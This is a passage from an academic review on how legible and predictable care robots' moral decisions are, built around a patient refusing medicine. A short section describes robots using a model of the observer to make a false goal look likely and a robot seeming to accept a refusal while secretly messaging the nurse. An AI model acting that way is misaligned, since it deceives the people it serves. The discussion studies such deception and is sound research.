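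Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues had earlier sorted these terms by what the observer is unsure about (*Explicability?*, 2018). For explicability and predictability, the observer takes the goal as known and has expectations about the plan. Legibility reduces doubt about the goal itself. Suppose the patient knows the robot is fetching her pills and is surprised when it goes by way of the bathroom. This is a problem of explicability, because she has no doubt about the goal. If she sees the robot set off and can't tell whether it is going for the pills or the phone, its conduct is illegible.

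The meaning of "transparency" is less settled. Chakraborti and colleagues list it as another name for legibility, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) treats transparent planning and legible planning as equivalent. Outside the planning literature, the word covers far more, including the manuals and decision logs specified in the IEEE standard. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) defines legibility itself differently, as how correctly people interpret a message from the robot, such as a light signal, so a robot could be legible while standing still.

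*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful distinction. It groups predictability and legibility as *behavioral intelligibility*, which concerns what the robot is about to do and why it is moving as it is. It discusses transparency separately, under *perceptual alignment*, which concerns whether people judge the robot's abilities, reliability and role correctly. People could understand a robot's movements and still misjudge its abilities. The patient may see at once that it is reaching for her heart drug but wrongly assume that it can tell one white tablet from another.

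### From goals to moral priorities

An observer can see a goal such as a bottle on a table, but not a moral priority such as putting the patient's autonomy before her welfare. Extending legibility to ethical decisions therefore takes several steps.

Legibility can be scored for single actions as well as for continuous movements. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) examines a method that rewards a robot for each action according to how well that action reveals its objective. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) builds on models in which the observer infers the robot's "type", which can be a goal, an intention or a capability. The mathematics would also allow a type to be a moral priority. The paper's own version lets the type change while the robot acts, as a robot's priority might after a second missed dose.

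The value of legible conduct depends on which fact it reveals. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way. When the robot moved so as to make its destination obvious, people rated its competence at 4.6 out of 9. They gave about 5.7 to robots that signalled which side they would pass on and adjusted to the walker. In a hallway, the robot's destination was already clear. Similarly, a patient who has just refused a pill already knows that the robot is there to get her to take it. She needs to know what it will give up when that aim conflicts with her wishes, and perhaps whether it took her refusal to mean "no" or "later". *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses a related need in robots that help a person steer, which have no goal of their own and must show what they infer the user wants.

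*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* comes closer than any other study in this literature to examining a moral priority. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated car fixed weights for such things as distance from other vehicles, acceleration and reaching its lane, which determined whether it would cut in ahead of another car or brake and merge behind. People watched a few examples, then picked the car's likely path in new situations from four options. They had to learn how the car traded safety against efficiency, which is at least partly an ethical matter.

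The same method can describe the case of the refused medicine. In this invented example, the patient initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be autonomy-first or welfare-first. She refuses a pill. The robot might respond with an ordinary reminder, as either kind of robot often would. It might instead take a pointed step back, lowering the tray and rolling a metre away from the bed, which a welfare-first robot would hardly ever do. The table adds an extreme gesture, in which the robot retreats to the front door and switches itself off.

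| What the robot does | Probability if autonomy-first | Probability if welfare-first | Belief in autonomy-first afterwards | The same, if she allows for an "unknown" robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reminder | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Pointed step back | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Retreats and switches off | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The fourth column comes from Bayes' rule. For the reminder it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or 0.55, so the patient has learned almost nothing. For the step back it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02), or 0.94. An autonomy-first robot is only half as likely to step back as to give the reminder, so stepping back is less predictable. But it is far more legible, because a welfare-first robot would rarely do it. The reminder favours autonomy-first by 1.2 to 1 and the step back by 15 to 1, so the patient would need about fifteen reminders to learn as much as from one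 step back.

In the last column, she starts with a probability of 0.45 for each priority and 0.10 for an "unknown" robot, which is equally likely to do any of ten things, including the extreme gesture. Her conclusions from the reminder and the step back are much the same as before. The extreme gesture was the best evidence when she had only two priorities in mind, but now it convinces her that something is wrong with the robot. A trust region for moral conduct would have to rule out such gestures.

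### Where the comparison with motion breaks down

The calculation gives a clear result because the example supplies everything that would be hard to find out. It assumes, for instance, that the robot can have only two priorities. A robot arm at a table could be reaching for only a few things, but a step back from the bed is consistent with many values. The robot's operator might have set it to spare the nurse unnecessary calls. If the patient considers all three priorities equally likely at first, and a robot with this third priority would step back as often as an autonomy-first one, the probability she gives to autonomy-first rises only to 0.48. She would be right to think that the robot doesn't put her welfare first, but she couldn't tell whether it is respecting her autonomy or saving the nurse's time.

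Assigning the probabilities is a deeper problem. The motion formalism derives them from the cost function, and a preference for short paths is a fair first approximation for movement, even though it failed for HERB. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that no such default exists for tasks in general, where people's expectations can differ vastly. The problem is surely worse for moral conduct. One patient will take a second reminder as nagging, while another will take it as a courtesy that leaves the decision with her. These patients would assign different probabilities to a reminder from an autonomy-first robot, and neither would be wrong.

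Pagliarani and colleagues accept that people's expectations are rarely available as an explicit cost function, so they propose estimating them from movements that people would choose or endorse and from the times people step in to correct the robot. This may work for handing over a cup, but for ethical decisions it risks confusing what people want with what they expect. Chakraborti and colleagues say experiments in this field can easily blur that distinction. The patient may want the robot to accept her refusal but expect it to tell the nurse, in which case a model built from what she endorses would be wrong about what surprises her.

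Situations that reveal a robot's priorities are also rare. Huang and colleagues note that a car on an empty highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its priorities, and most of the 21,216 driving situations in their simulation were just as uninformative. On most days the patient takes her pills, and a robot that puts her autonomy first behaves the same as one that puts her welfare first. She could live with the robot for months before she first refuses her pills and its response shows which it puts first.

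When people see a revealing case, they can read too much into it. In the driving study, participants who had seen the car take only one of two opposite courses, such as merging ahead, tended to assume that it always would. They were then worse at predicting the other course than people who had seen neither. The number of examples made almost no difference to how well people did (the correlation was 0.03), but seeing both courses made a large difference. So a patient who has watched the robot back down three times over a refused vitamin may be less prepared for what it does when a heart drug is refused than if she had seen nothing.

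Huang and colleagues suggest an introductory phase in which the robot shows examples of its behavior chosen to reveal its aims. The best set in their experiments was chosen using a model of how people actually infer a robot's aims, then extended to cover every course of action. It outperformed a random set, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). A care robot could do something similar on its first day by acting out how it would respond if a patient refused a vitamin, and then a heart drug.

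But an act is weaker evidence of a robot's aims if a designer chose it for its effect on the observer. Planning researchers treat deception as the reverse of legibility. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how a robot can use the same model of the observer that helps it reveal its goal to keep several goals plausible, or to make a false one look the most likely. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the observer cannot tell from the conduct alone whether it is leading to a true conclusion. A manufacturer who knows that patients like to feel respected has a motive to program the step back into any robot, whatever its priority. If the patient suspects that a welfare-first robot would step back 20% of the time for appearances, the gesture raises her probability that the robot is autonomy-first to 0.60 instead of 0.94.

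This kind of staging is easy in the medicine case because the act that matters most to the patient's privacy leaves no trace in the room. She can see the robot reach for a bottle, but she can't tell that it is messaging the nurse unless it announces this. If it rolled back from the bed while sending the message, she would be almost certain that it had accepted her refusal, and only the nurse would know that it hadn't.

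## What people expect robots to decide, and what makes them trust the decision

A patient may have some idea of what a care robot should do if she refuses a pill, even if she has never been in that situation. Psychologists study such ideas mostly by giving people a *vignette*, a short written story about a robot, and asking them to judge what happens in it.

The word "expect" can mislead here. People may think a robot should make a certain choice, approve of the choice after the robot makes it, or predict it beforehand.

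### A robot at the railway switch

In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues compared people's judgements of robots and humans in two online experiments with 316 participants. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical question about whether it is right to kill one person to save several. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) lightly revised the story for *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*. In their version, a repairman or an advanced repair robot is checking a railway switch in a coal mine and notices a train that has lost its brakes. The train will kill four miners unless the repairman or robot flips the switch, which would send it onto a side track where it would kill one miner. Each participant reads about either the repairman or the robot and says whether flipping the switch is morally permissible. Participants then learn the decision and rate how much blame the repairman or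 robot deserves.

In the 2015 experiments, people expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to flip the switch and sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. They blamed the repairman more for flipping the switch than for doing nothing, although they generally thought flipping it was permissible.

Later work has given little support to this difference in expectation. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from the first experiment and found that 73.5% of participants had thought the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the human. With only 127 people, a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Later replications in the United States found no difference. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites thirteen studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025, in which people again held humans and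 robots to similar norms.

The difference in blame has held up better, since people in those thirteen studies still blamed robots more than humans for standing by. The effect is small, averaging d = 0.25 across earlier studies with more than 3,000 Americans (psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium).

People apply the same norm to the repairman and the robot but blame the robot more for breaking it. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily put themselves in the repairman's place and see why he might hold back from killing someone, but find it harder to imagine what could have made a robot hold back. If so, the gap in blame comes from the observer model, because people use their own experience to fill in a human's reasons but cannot do the same for a robot.

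### Culture and appearance

By contrast, an earlier Japanese study by Komatsu found that people's judgements of wrongness depended neither on who acted nor on what they did, according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. That study differed from the American ones in several ways, so Komatsu and colleagues ran closer comparisons. In the second, the repairman or robot could stop the train by opening a chute, which would drop one miner to his death. The analysis covered 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States.

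| Judgement | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the chute is permissible (Japan) | 50.6% | 39.7% |
| Opening the chute is permissible (US) | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Average blame for opening it (both countries) | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Average blame for not opening it (both countries) | 23.7 | 14.3 |

Japanese participants were more willing to let the robot intervene than to let the human do so, but Americans were not. The pattern of blame did not differ significantly between the countries, although the American blame result was not significant by itself, perhaps because the sample was smaller. The difference in blame between the robot and the human was clearer among people who had called the intervention permissible and then read that nobody intervened. In both countries, they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

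These figures leave out people who refused to judge a robot morally, for instance because they thought it only follows its programming. Among participants who had read about the robot, Komatsu and colleagues excluded 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese.

A robot's looks might also affect what people think it should do. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz (2016) paired the mine story with drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI or a human. In the first of three experiments, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot more for holding back than for acting (31.4 against 24.0), but blamed the human far more for acting than for holding back (47.9 against 27.8). They also blamed the humanoid robot more for acting, even though the text described both robots identically.

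Malle and Scheutz concluded that people judge mechanical robots differently from humanoid ones, but the evidence for this is thin. The direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern. In a third, with 423, the contrast between the mechanical robot and the human reappeared with borderline significance (p = 0.08). In the first experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot also depended on wording, and disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it "onto the side rail".

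In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) used photographs instead of drawings and got a result that partly conflicts with theirs. The uncanny valley is the unease many people feel about robots that look almost human. Laakasuo showed each of 624 people a photograph of a man or one of four real robots, then described dilemmas in which the agent would be directly involved in any killing, for example by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley. People judged the sacrifice somewhat less moral when one of the two creepiest robots made it than when the man or a pleasant-looking robot did. When the agent refused, people approved more of the creepy robots than of the others.

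One of those two robots looked almost human and the other very mechanical, so human likeness alone can't explain the result. Laakasuo thinks the conflict with Malle and Scheutz comes mainly from the dilemmas, since flipping a switch is less personal than pushing someone. The effects were small, and in a second study, in which 221 visitors to a Finnish library saw computer-generated faces, neither the face nor the decision made a significant difference. Designers can't yet use this work to choose a care robot's face.

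### When people see the programmers

The mine story doesn't mention the people who built the robot. Chen and Xie tested the effect of mentioning them by dividing 1,002 American adults among four versions. One version featured the repairman and another featured the robot. A third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and in the fourth, participants judged the engineers for programming it.

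| Participants judged | Sacrifice is permissible | Sacrifice should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| The robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot much the same, in line with Malle's later studies. The second and third versions described the same robot, but mentioning the engineers lowered the share of people who thought it should sacrifice the miner by about ten percentage points (p = 0.008). Fewer people called the sacrifice permissible for the programmed robot than for the repairman, but the difference in what people thought each should do was not significant.

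Chen and Xie offer two explanations, which their data can't separate. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule. People judging the engineers are judging a policy that will apply every time a train loses its brakes, rather than a single act like the repairman's. Similarly, a nurse who reports one refused pill is deciding about one evening, but a manufacturer whose care robot reports every second refusal of a heart drug has made a rule for all its customers. If this explanation is right, people may judge a robot more strictly once they know its policy, even if they had no objection to its individual choices.

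The other explanation is that people object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. When participants explained their answers, 7.6% of those who read about the robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, rising to 12.4% when the story mentioned the programmers. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found a similar reluctance across driving, law, medicine and war. They traced it in nine studies, partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind.

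The mine story didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People might be more lenient about behaviour that no engineer deliberately chose, or they might be more alarmed by it.

In this experiment, some people's view of whether the sacrifice was permissible didn't match their view of whether it should happen. Across all four versions, 89 people said that it was impermissible but should happen anyway, and 43 said that it was permissible but shouldn't happen.

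### The unwilling patient

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied a case much closer to a home-care robot letting a patient skip a pill than to a robot letting four miners die by doing nothing. A doctor orders a nurse, either human or robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. In four experiments with 2,150 people in total, participants preferred both kinds of nurse to disobey and respect the patient's wishes. They accepted force more readily from the human than from the robot.

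The researchers then varied the story to test other explanations for the result. They found the same result whether or not the nurse was described as competent, whether the patient lived or died afterwards, and whether or not the supervision was fully automated. An anthropologist on the team had also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, and found that their worries about nursing robots centred on autonomy and trust.

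People blame a robot for holding back in the mine case but want it to hold back at the bedside. The two cases differ in many ways, but together they count against the idea that people simply want robots to produce the best total outcome. Laakasuo describes a study of sea rescues by Sundvall and colleagues that also counts against it. In the study, two drunk people had caused an accident that also endangered an innocent person. Participants condemned a robot for saving the two drunk people instead of the innocent one, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

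The home-care robot can't force anyone to take a pill, and its options are much milder. Vanderelst and Willems found that the degree of interference matters. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, people generally rejected a care robot's violations of autonomy, but their ratings depended on whether it repeated a request or gave the medicine by force, and on how serious the patient's condition was. Notifying a nurse falls between those two actions, but it also takes away some of the patient's privacy, an effect that forced-medication scenarios don't test.

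### Trust in the machine that decides

People don't always trust the agent whose decision they prefer. Malle and Scheutz also asked participants how much they would trust and rely on the agent in the mine, how intelligent it was, and how well its co-workers liked it. In the first experiment, agents that flipped the switch got better ratings than those that didn't. This was true even of the human, whom participants blamed more for flipping it.

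*Ethics 4.0* (2023) found a similar split in how people judge healthcare agents. Researchers randomly assigned 524 people to one of eight stories in which a human or robot agent responds to a patient who refuses medication. Participants saw agents that respected the patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than agents that put the patient's health first. Agents that put health first seemed more trustworthy if they talked about what the patient would gain from the medicine.

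This is a problem for anyone who wants to use trust ratings to judge whether a care robot behaves well, because a manufacturer could raise its robot's ratings by making it more likely to override patients. The participants were also reading about someone else's refusal, and a patient whose own wishes the robot had just overridden might trust it much less.

Trust may also depend on how the robot behaves and what it explains, apart from what it decides. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) showed each of 322 people one of eight illustrated scenarios about a robot on its way to a charging station. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low explainability, legibility and predictability. Participants rated how transparent the robot seemed and how much they trusted it, with separate scores for *performance trust* (whether it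 seemed capable and reliable) and *moral trust* (whether it seemed ethical and sincere).

Explainability and legibility affected both performance trust and moral trust. Predictability affected performance trust but had no significant effect on moral trust. This is plausible, since a robot can be predictably callous, but it is weak evidence that predictability does nothing for moral trust. Two effects of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The robot also made no ethical decision, since its only goal was to recharge, so the study doesn't show whether a patient would trust a care robot more if she could foresee which refusals it would report.

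In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and answered questions in English, German or Italian. This time the researchers made all three qualities high together or low together, so there is no way to tell which one affected trust. The more transparent version raised performance trust (d = 0.73) about twice as much as moral trust (d = 0.38).

The first experiment also gives a reason to be careful with people's reports that a robot is predictable. Participants rated statements such as "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions". Changing the robot's explanations affected these ratings more than changing its predictability did (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for, was 0.12 against 0.07). A robot that explains itself well may therefore make people feel they can foresee what it will do even when they can't.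 This fits Schuff and colleagues' finding that feeling able to predict a program had almost no correlation with predicting it correctly.

Hindsight may also have raised the ratings, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. People rated Pepper's predictability after watching it reach its goal, and ordinary events tend to look predictable once they have happened. The ratings still differed between the two videos, so hindsight did not hide the effect, but rating predictability afterwards is a poor substitute for predicting what the robot will do.

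### Judging a story and forecasting a robot

Almost everything known about these expectations comes from studies in which people read stories. Chen and Xie acknowledge that a runaway train may prompt a different kind of reasoning from real decisions, and that yes-or-no answers hide how torn people are. Written stories also leave out a robot's voice, body and movement, which are most of what a patient can judge it by, so readers have to imagine them. When Komatsu and colleagues asked people to pick the robot they had imagined from six pictures, Japanese participants chose certain machine-like robots more often than Americans did, and about a tenth of the Americans had not imagined any particular robot.

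One live experiment suggests that the vignette studies aren't entirely misleading. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes how 40 students did a scavenger hunt with a robot named Robovie, which miscounted the items they had found and cost them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% held it at least somewhat morally accountable, close to the two thirds willing to blame a robot in the vignette studies. But losing $20 is a minor harm, and the experiment tested whether people would blame a robot, not what they thought it should have done.

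None of these experiments scored people's forecasts of a real robot's ethical decisions. The mine story couldn't test this because its robot doesn't exist and the experimenters chose at random whether it flipped the switch, so even a confident forecast would have been right only about half the time. Laakasuo did ask participants, before any decision, how moral the agent in the photograph seemed, but that is different from asking what it would choose. The man scored highest and the most humanlike robot lowest. When that robot sacrificed someone, people rated the decision about as low as they had first rated the robot.

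Agreement about what a robot should do doesn't show that people can predict what it will do. Even if 79% of Americans think a robot should flip the switch, a particular robot may be built not to. To find out whether a patient can predict what the robot in her home will choose, researchers would have to compare her predictions with what that robot does. Huang and colleagues came closest in their driving study, where they scored people's predictions of how a car would trade safety against efficiency, but the car was simulated.

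## Must a robot's moral decisions be predictable?

A patient who refuses a pill may wrongly predict what her robot will do. If she was entitled to foresee its decision, the robot's makers failed to give her something they owed her. Otherwise, she simply misjudged the robot. Several writers have argued that someone is entitled to foresee a robot's moral decisions, but they mean different people, and none of their arguments justifies a demand to foresee every decision.

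### Planning around a machine

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare AI systems to courts. Judges follow earlier rulings whenever they can, a principle called *stare decisis*. This helps people plan, since two companies can write a useful contract only if they know how a court would enforce it. An engineer might still wonder why anyone would tie the future to the past when technology keeps improving. On this view, the law exists more to give citizens stable surroundings in which to run their own lives than to produce the best result in every case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want AI systems that take over social functions to be "predictable to those they govern".

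The argument needs three premises:

1. People need to foresee how those with power over them will act if they are to plan their lives.
2. This foresight is worth some loss in the quality of individual decisions.
3. A machine that takes over a social function also takes over the obligations that went with it.

Knowing the odds of a robot's decision may not be enough to plan around it. People use odds to plan for illness and bad weather, but odds mostly help those who face a risk many times or can insure against it. Suppose the patient's daughter is coming to lunch on Sunday, and the patient knows that if she refuses her morning pill, there is a 50% chance that the nurse will phone during the meal. This forecast is as accurate as it could be, but it doesn't help her decide whether to refuse. She needs a rule that depends on things she can check for herself, for example that the robot never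 sends a non-urgent message before evening, or that it reports only refusals of heart drugs.

Predictability doesn't always justify keeping a bad rule. Courts overturn their own precedents when these are bad enough, and robots with a bad rule would repeat the same mistake in every home. However, a court that changes course usually does so in public and gives reasons, so people can adjust. A manufacturer could do the same by announcing that from 1 March its robots will report a second refusal of an antibiotic. Such improvements are consistent with the premise, provided they are large enough to justify upsetting people's plans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't treat predictability as overriding either. They list it with responsibility, transparency and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration" as one of several criteria.

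The comparison with a court is the weakest part of the argument, because nurses and relatives did the robot's job before and nobody bound them to precedent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky limit their claim to machines that do thinking work with a social side. They say that programming a robot arm not to crush people is no more a new ethical problem than designing a flame-retardant sofa. Deciding whether to report a refusal is work of this kind, but if the robot inherits only a nurse's obligations, they are much looser than a judge's.

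A better reason to hold the robot to a stricter standard than a nurse is that its manufacturer makes one rule for all its customers. That rule is more like a law than like the habits of a nurse, whose patients get to know her and can argue with her.

Even courts don't make every decision foreseeable. A lawyer can usually tell a client how a plain breach of contract will turn out, but the disputes that reach a judge tend to be the doubtful ones. The planning argument therefore supports policy-level predictability, and act-level predictability in ordinary cases. A patient should be able to predict what the robot will do if she refuses a vitamin, but she can't demand the same certainty about a case on which nurses would disagree.

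### Trusting a machine

Alaieri and Vellino argue that as robots take on more tasks that affect people's safety, health and lives, people will need to trust that the robots follow ethical principles. They think this trust would come from repeated good experiences with a robot's decisions, and from decisions that people can predict beforehand and the robot can explain afterwards. They conclude that people need to know which principles a robot applies and that it applies them deterministically and predictably.

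Alaieri and Vellino ask that people have grounds for trusting a robot, which is a more demanding standard than trust alone. In their view, someone who cannot assess whether a robot's decision was valid has no grounds for trusting it, however comfortable they feel. This standard addresses the objection that trust is the wrong aim because people can trust a machine that doesn't deserve it. In the *Ethics 4.0* experiment, for instance, people found agents more trustworthy when the agents put a patient's health before her autonomy.

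It is less clear that such grounds require knowing the robot's principles. Most patients couldn't name their doctor's ethical principles. They rely on the doctor's record and on the licensing system that let the doctor practise. The "repeated positive experiences" that Alaieri and Vellino mention are evidence of the same kind. But a record covers only the kinds of case that have come up. If a robot has handled 300 refusals of vitamins well, that is little evidence of how it would handle a refusal of a heart drug.

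Knowing a principle would let the patient predict what the robot would do in the new case, but only if the patient also knew how the robot ranked that principle against its others. A patient who knew that the Andersons' robot has duties to prevent harm and to respect autonomy still couldn't predict whether it would email the supervisor, because that depends on how the robot weighs one duty against the other. The trust argument therefore supports patients knowing the robot's priorities, which is a form of policy-level predictability and requires more than a list of its values.

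Determinism adds little, since a deterministic robot can be impossible to predict. One of Alaieri and Vellino's examples suggests requiring dependable limits on a robot's behaviour instead. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter, and users soon coaxed it into making racist and sexist remarks. Alaieri and Vellino cite it as a machine that was hard to trust because its programmers couldn't predict its behaviour. Such a limit on what Tay could say would have prevented the damage without anyone having to foresee its individual tweets, although, as they point out, software at the time couldn't recognise all the ways in which a remark can offend.

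Alaieri and Vellino also leave room for people to trust decisions they did not foresee. If a robot makes a correct choice that looks wrong, they think a good explanation could win people over, and enough such explanations might eventually convince people that robots make better ethical decisions than humans do.

### Keeping control

The control argument starts from the duty of whoever deploys a machine to keep the harm it does within acceptable bounds. Once the machine is choosing for itself, that person's last chance to exercise judgement may be before it starts. They cannot keep its effects within bounds without knowing roughly what those effects could be, so they should not deploy a machine whose effects they cannot foresee.

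Hospitals might seem to be a counterexample to the whole argument, because they send out nurses every day without being able to predict what each one will do. But a nurse has duties of her own. She can refuse a bad instruction, and she answers for her mistakes. A robot can't answer for anything, so the duty to keep its effects within bounds stays with the people who deploy it. (Whether some harms would then have nobody to answer for them is a separate problem, and it depends partly on whether anyone can explain the decision.)

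A supervising nurse can often step in later, so the claim about the last chance to exercise judgement is not always true. If the robot accepts a patient's refusal at nine in the morning, she may have hours to read the log and phone the patient. But she cannot unsend a message the robot has sent to the family. The control argument is therefore much stronger for quick or irreversible choices than for those that leave time to intervene.

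People can also limit a robot's effects without forecasting them. If a factory puts a fence around a robot arm, nobody has to know where the arm will swing. This is more a way of meeting the predictability requirement than an objection to it. Someone responsible for a machine needs to know only the worst it could do, and the fence lets the factory foresee that the arm will not hit anyone outside it.

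The arguments therefore make different demands on the home-care robot:

| Argument | Who must foresee | What they must foresee | What it asks of the home-care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The patient | The general pattern, and the particular choice in ordinary cases | A rule she can check for herself, and notice before it changes |
| Trust | Anyone who has to rely on the robot | Its priorities when principles conflict | A known ranking of welfare, autonomy and privacy |
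| Control | The nurse and the manufacturer | The limits | A dependable bound on the worst it can do before someone can step in |

A robot could easily be predictable enough for the nurse but not for the patient. If the nurse knows that the worst it can do is send her an unnecessary message, she has all the control she needs. The patient may still not know when the robot will message the nurse.

### When a better judge surprises people

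A robot with better moral judgement than the people around it would sometimes do things they didn't expect. If they could predict all its choices by asking what they would do themselves, its judgement would be no better than theirs. Strictly requiring robots to be predictable might therefore prevent them from ever improving on human decisions.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concede that it may be impossible to foresee a general intelligence's particular acts. They argue that a machine that only carries out responses its designers planned in advance is safe only in situations they imagined. The designer of a toaster, for example, imagines bread going into it, and if someone puts in a cloth, it may catch fire. To be safe in other situations, a machine has to work out the consequences of its actions for itself, and then its designers can't list its actions beforehand.

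They also want people to be able to predict the systems that govern them. This can be consistent with their concession, because the planning argument is about machines that do a familiar social job and the concession is about machines facing problems that nobody has met before. The concession also doesn't extend to safety, where they still expect people to be able to foresee a limit.

Some surprises disrupt people's plans and others don't. Suppose the robot notices that the patient refuses only large tablets and asks whether she would like the medicine as a liquid. Nobody predicted this, but it doesn't upset anyone's plans. If the robot phones her daughter instead, it takes away privacy she was counting on. By the planning argument, she can object to the phone call but not to the offer of a liquid.

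People who see a robot make a surprising decision can't easily tell whether it is wise or broken. For example, a nurse might think there is a 90% chance that a robot is an excellent judge and a 10% chance that it is faulty. An excellent judge would surprise her in 2% of cases and a faulty robot in 10%. After one surprise, she should be only 64% sure that the robot is an excellent judge. After two in a row, she should be only 26% sure, and she would be right to switch it off, even if both decisions were better than hers would have been.

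If she had started out 99% sure, she would still be 80% sure after the same two surprises. So how far people can reasonably let a robot surprise them depends on the evidence they already have about it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say this evidence must come from a procedure that won't declare an AI safe unless it is. They compare an assurance of safety made without such a procedure to an alchemist's promise that the Philosopher's Stone will somehow turn lead into gold.

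A good moral judge would also consider the problems caused by surprising people. If the patient has arranged her week around the robot's routine, the robot has a reason to keep to it. That reason must sometimes be outweighed, since keeping to the routine might let her die. But the manufacturer can tell her in advance that if her life is in danger, the robot will call an ambulance without asking her, so that she knows about the exception as well as the rule.

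### Judgement without principles

Moral particularists don't think there is a complete set of correct moral principles for a robot to follow. According to Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to her, but in one of Dancy's examples it is no reason at all, because the friend had stolen the book from a library.

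In the medicine case, a patient's "no" is normally a reason to leave her alone. It may not be one if she is delirious with fever. If she has never refused anything before, it could even be a reason to call the nurse. A programmer could add both exceptions to the robot's rule, but a particularist would expect the exceptions never to end. If so, any set of principles short enough for a patient to learn would give the wrong answer in some cases.

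The philosopher Brad Hooker used predictability as an argument against particularism. If someone won't commit to any general principle, not even that a promise always counts for something, others have less reason to rely on that person's promises. Particularists reply that people are quite good at predicting how others will judge particular cases without a list of principles.

That reply is plausible for friends and colleagues but much less so for robots, because people usually predict each other's judgements by drawing on their own. Komatsu and colleagues suggested that people have trouble doing this even for a simple repair robot that fails to act. A patient who can't put herself in the robot's place has to rely more on rules or on long experience of its behaviour.

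Particularism does not rule out giving her such rules. People who doubt that morality consists of principles can still support a speed limit as a policy that people can follow and check, even though they know it is pointless on some empty roads at some hours. A care robot could work the same way, with a simple rule for clear refusals and an instruction to ask a person when it is unclear whether the patient is fit to decide. It would do worse than an ideal judge in some cases, but that may not be much of a loss, since no manufacturer can yet show that its robot is an ideal judge.

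### Predictable wrongdoers

A robot that at six each evening told the patient's whole family about her every refusal would be completely predictable, and it would still wrong her. So predictability can't make a decision right, and none of the three arguments implies that it can. But the example raises the question of whether predictability has any value in a robot that behaves badly.

Predictability has some value if people can act on it. The patient could complain to the manufacturer, switch the robot off at half past five, or refuse to have it in the house. A regulator could find the fault before the robot went on sale. But if the patient can do none of these things, knowing what the robot will do may make matters worse. She might pretend to swallow her pills, and nobody would know she had stopped taking them.

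People seem to give wrongdoers some moral credit for being predictable. In *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (2021), Turpin, Walker and colleagues asked people to judge someone facing a dilemma like the trolley problem. Participants rated those who sacrificed one person to save several as less predictable and less moral than those who refused. The moral preference for those who refused disappeared when the researchers made those who sacrificed someone seem more predictable. In *Better the Two Devils You Know, Than the One You Don't* (2021), Walker and colleagues found that people thought worse of someone who committed an assault for no intelligible reason than of someone who committed an assault and a theft for an ordinary bad motive.

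This preference makes sense with humans. It is easier to avoid a mugger who wants money and works in dark streets than someone who attacks people anywhere for no reason. But the studies measured how predictable people *seemed*, and Schuff and colleagues found that this can have little to do with how well anyone can predict a system. The findings may not carry over to machines either, since Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a robot's predictability had no significant effect on moral trust. The studies help explain why an unpredictable robot would make people uneasy, but they do not establish that anyone has a duty to make it predictable.

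### Autonomous weapons and the law

The control argument is strongest when a machine can kill, and in war it is partly a matter of law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors compare what they detect with a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore doesn't choose the particular target, and probably won't know exactly when or where it will strike.

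The law already prohibits weapons that users can't direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, this ban covers autonomous weapons whose design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what they do, because using them would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC takes the same view of a weapon that keeps learning after an attack begins and so applies force in ways its user didn't foresee.

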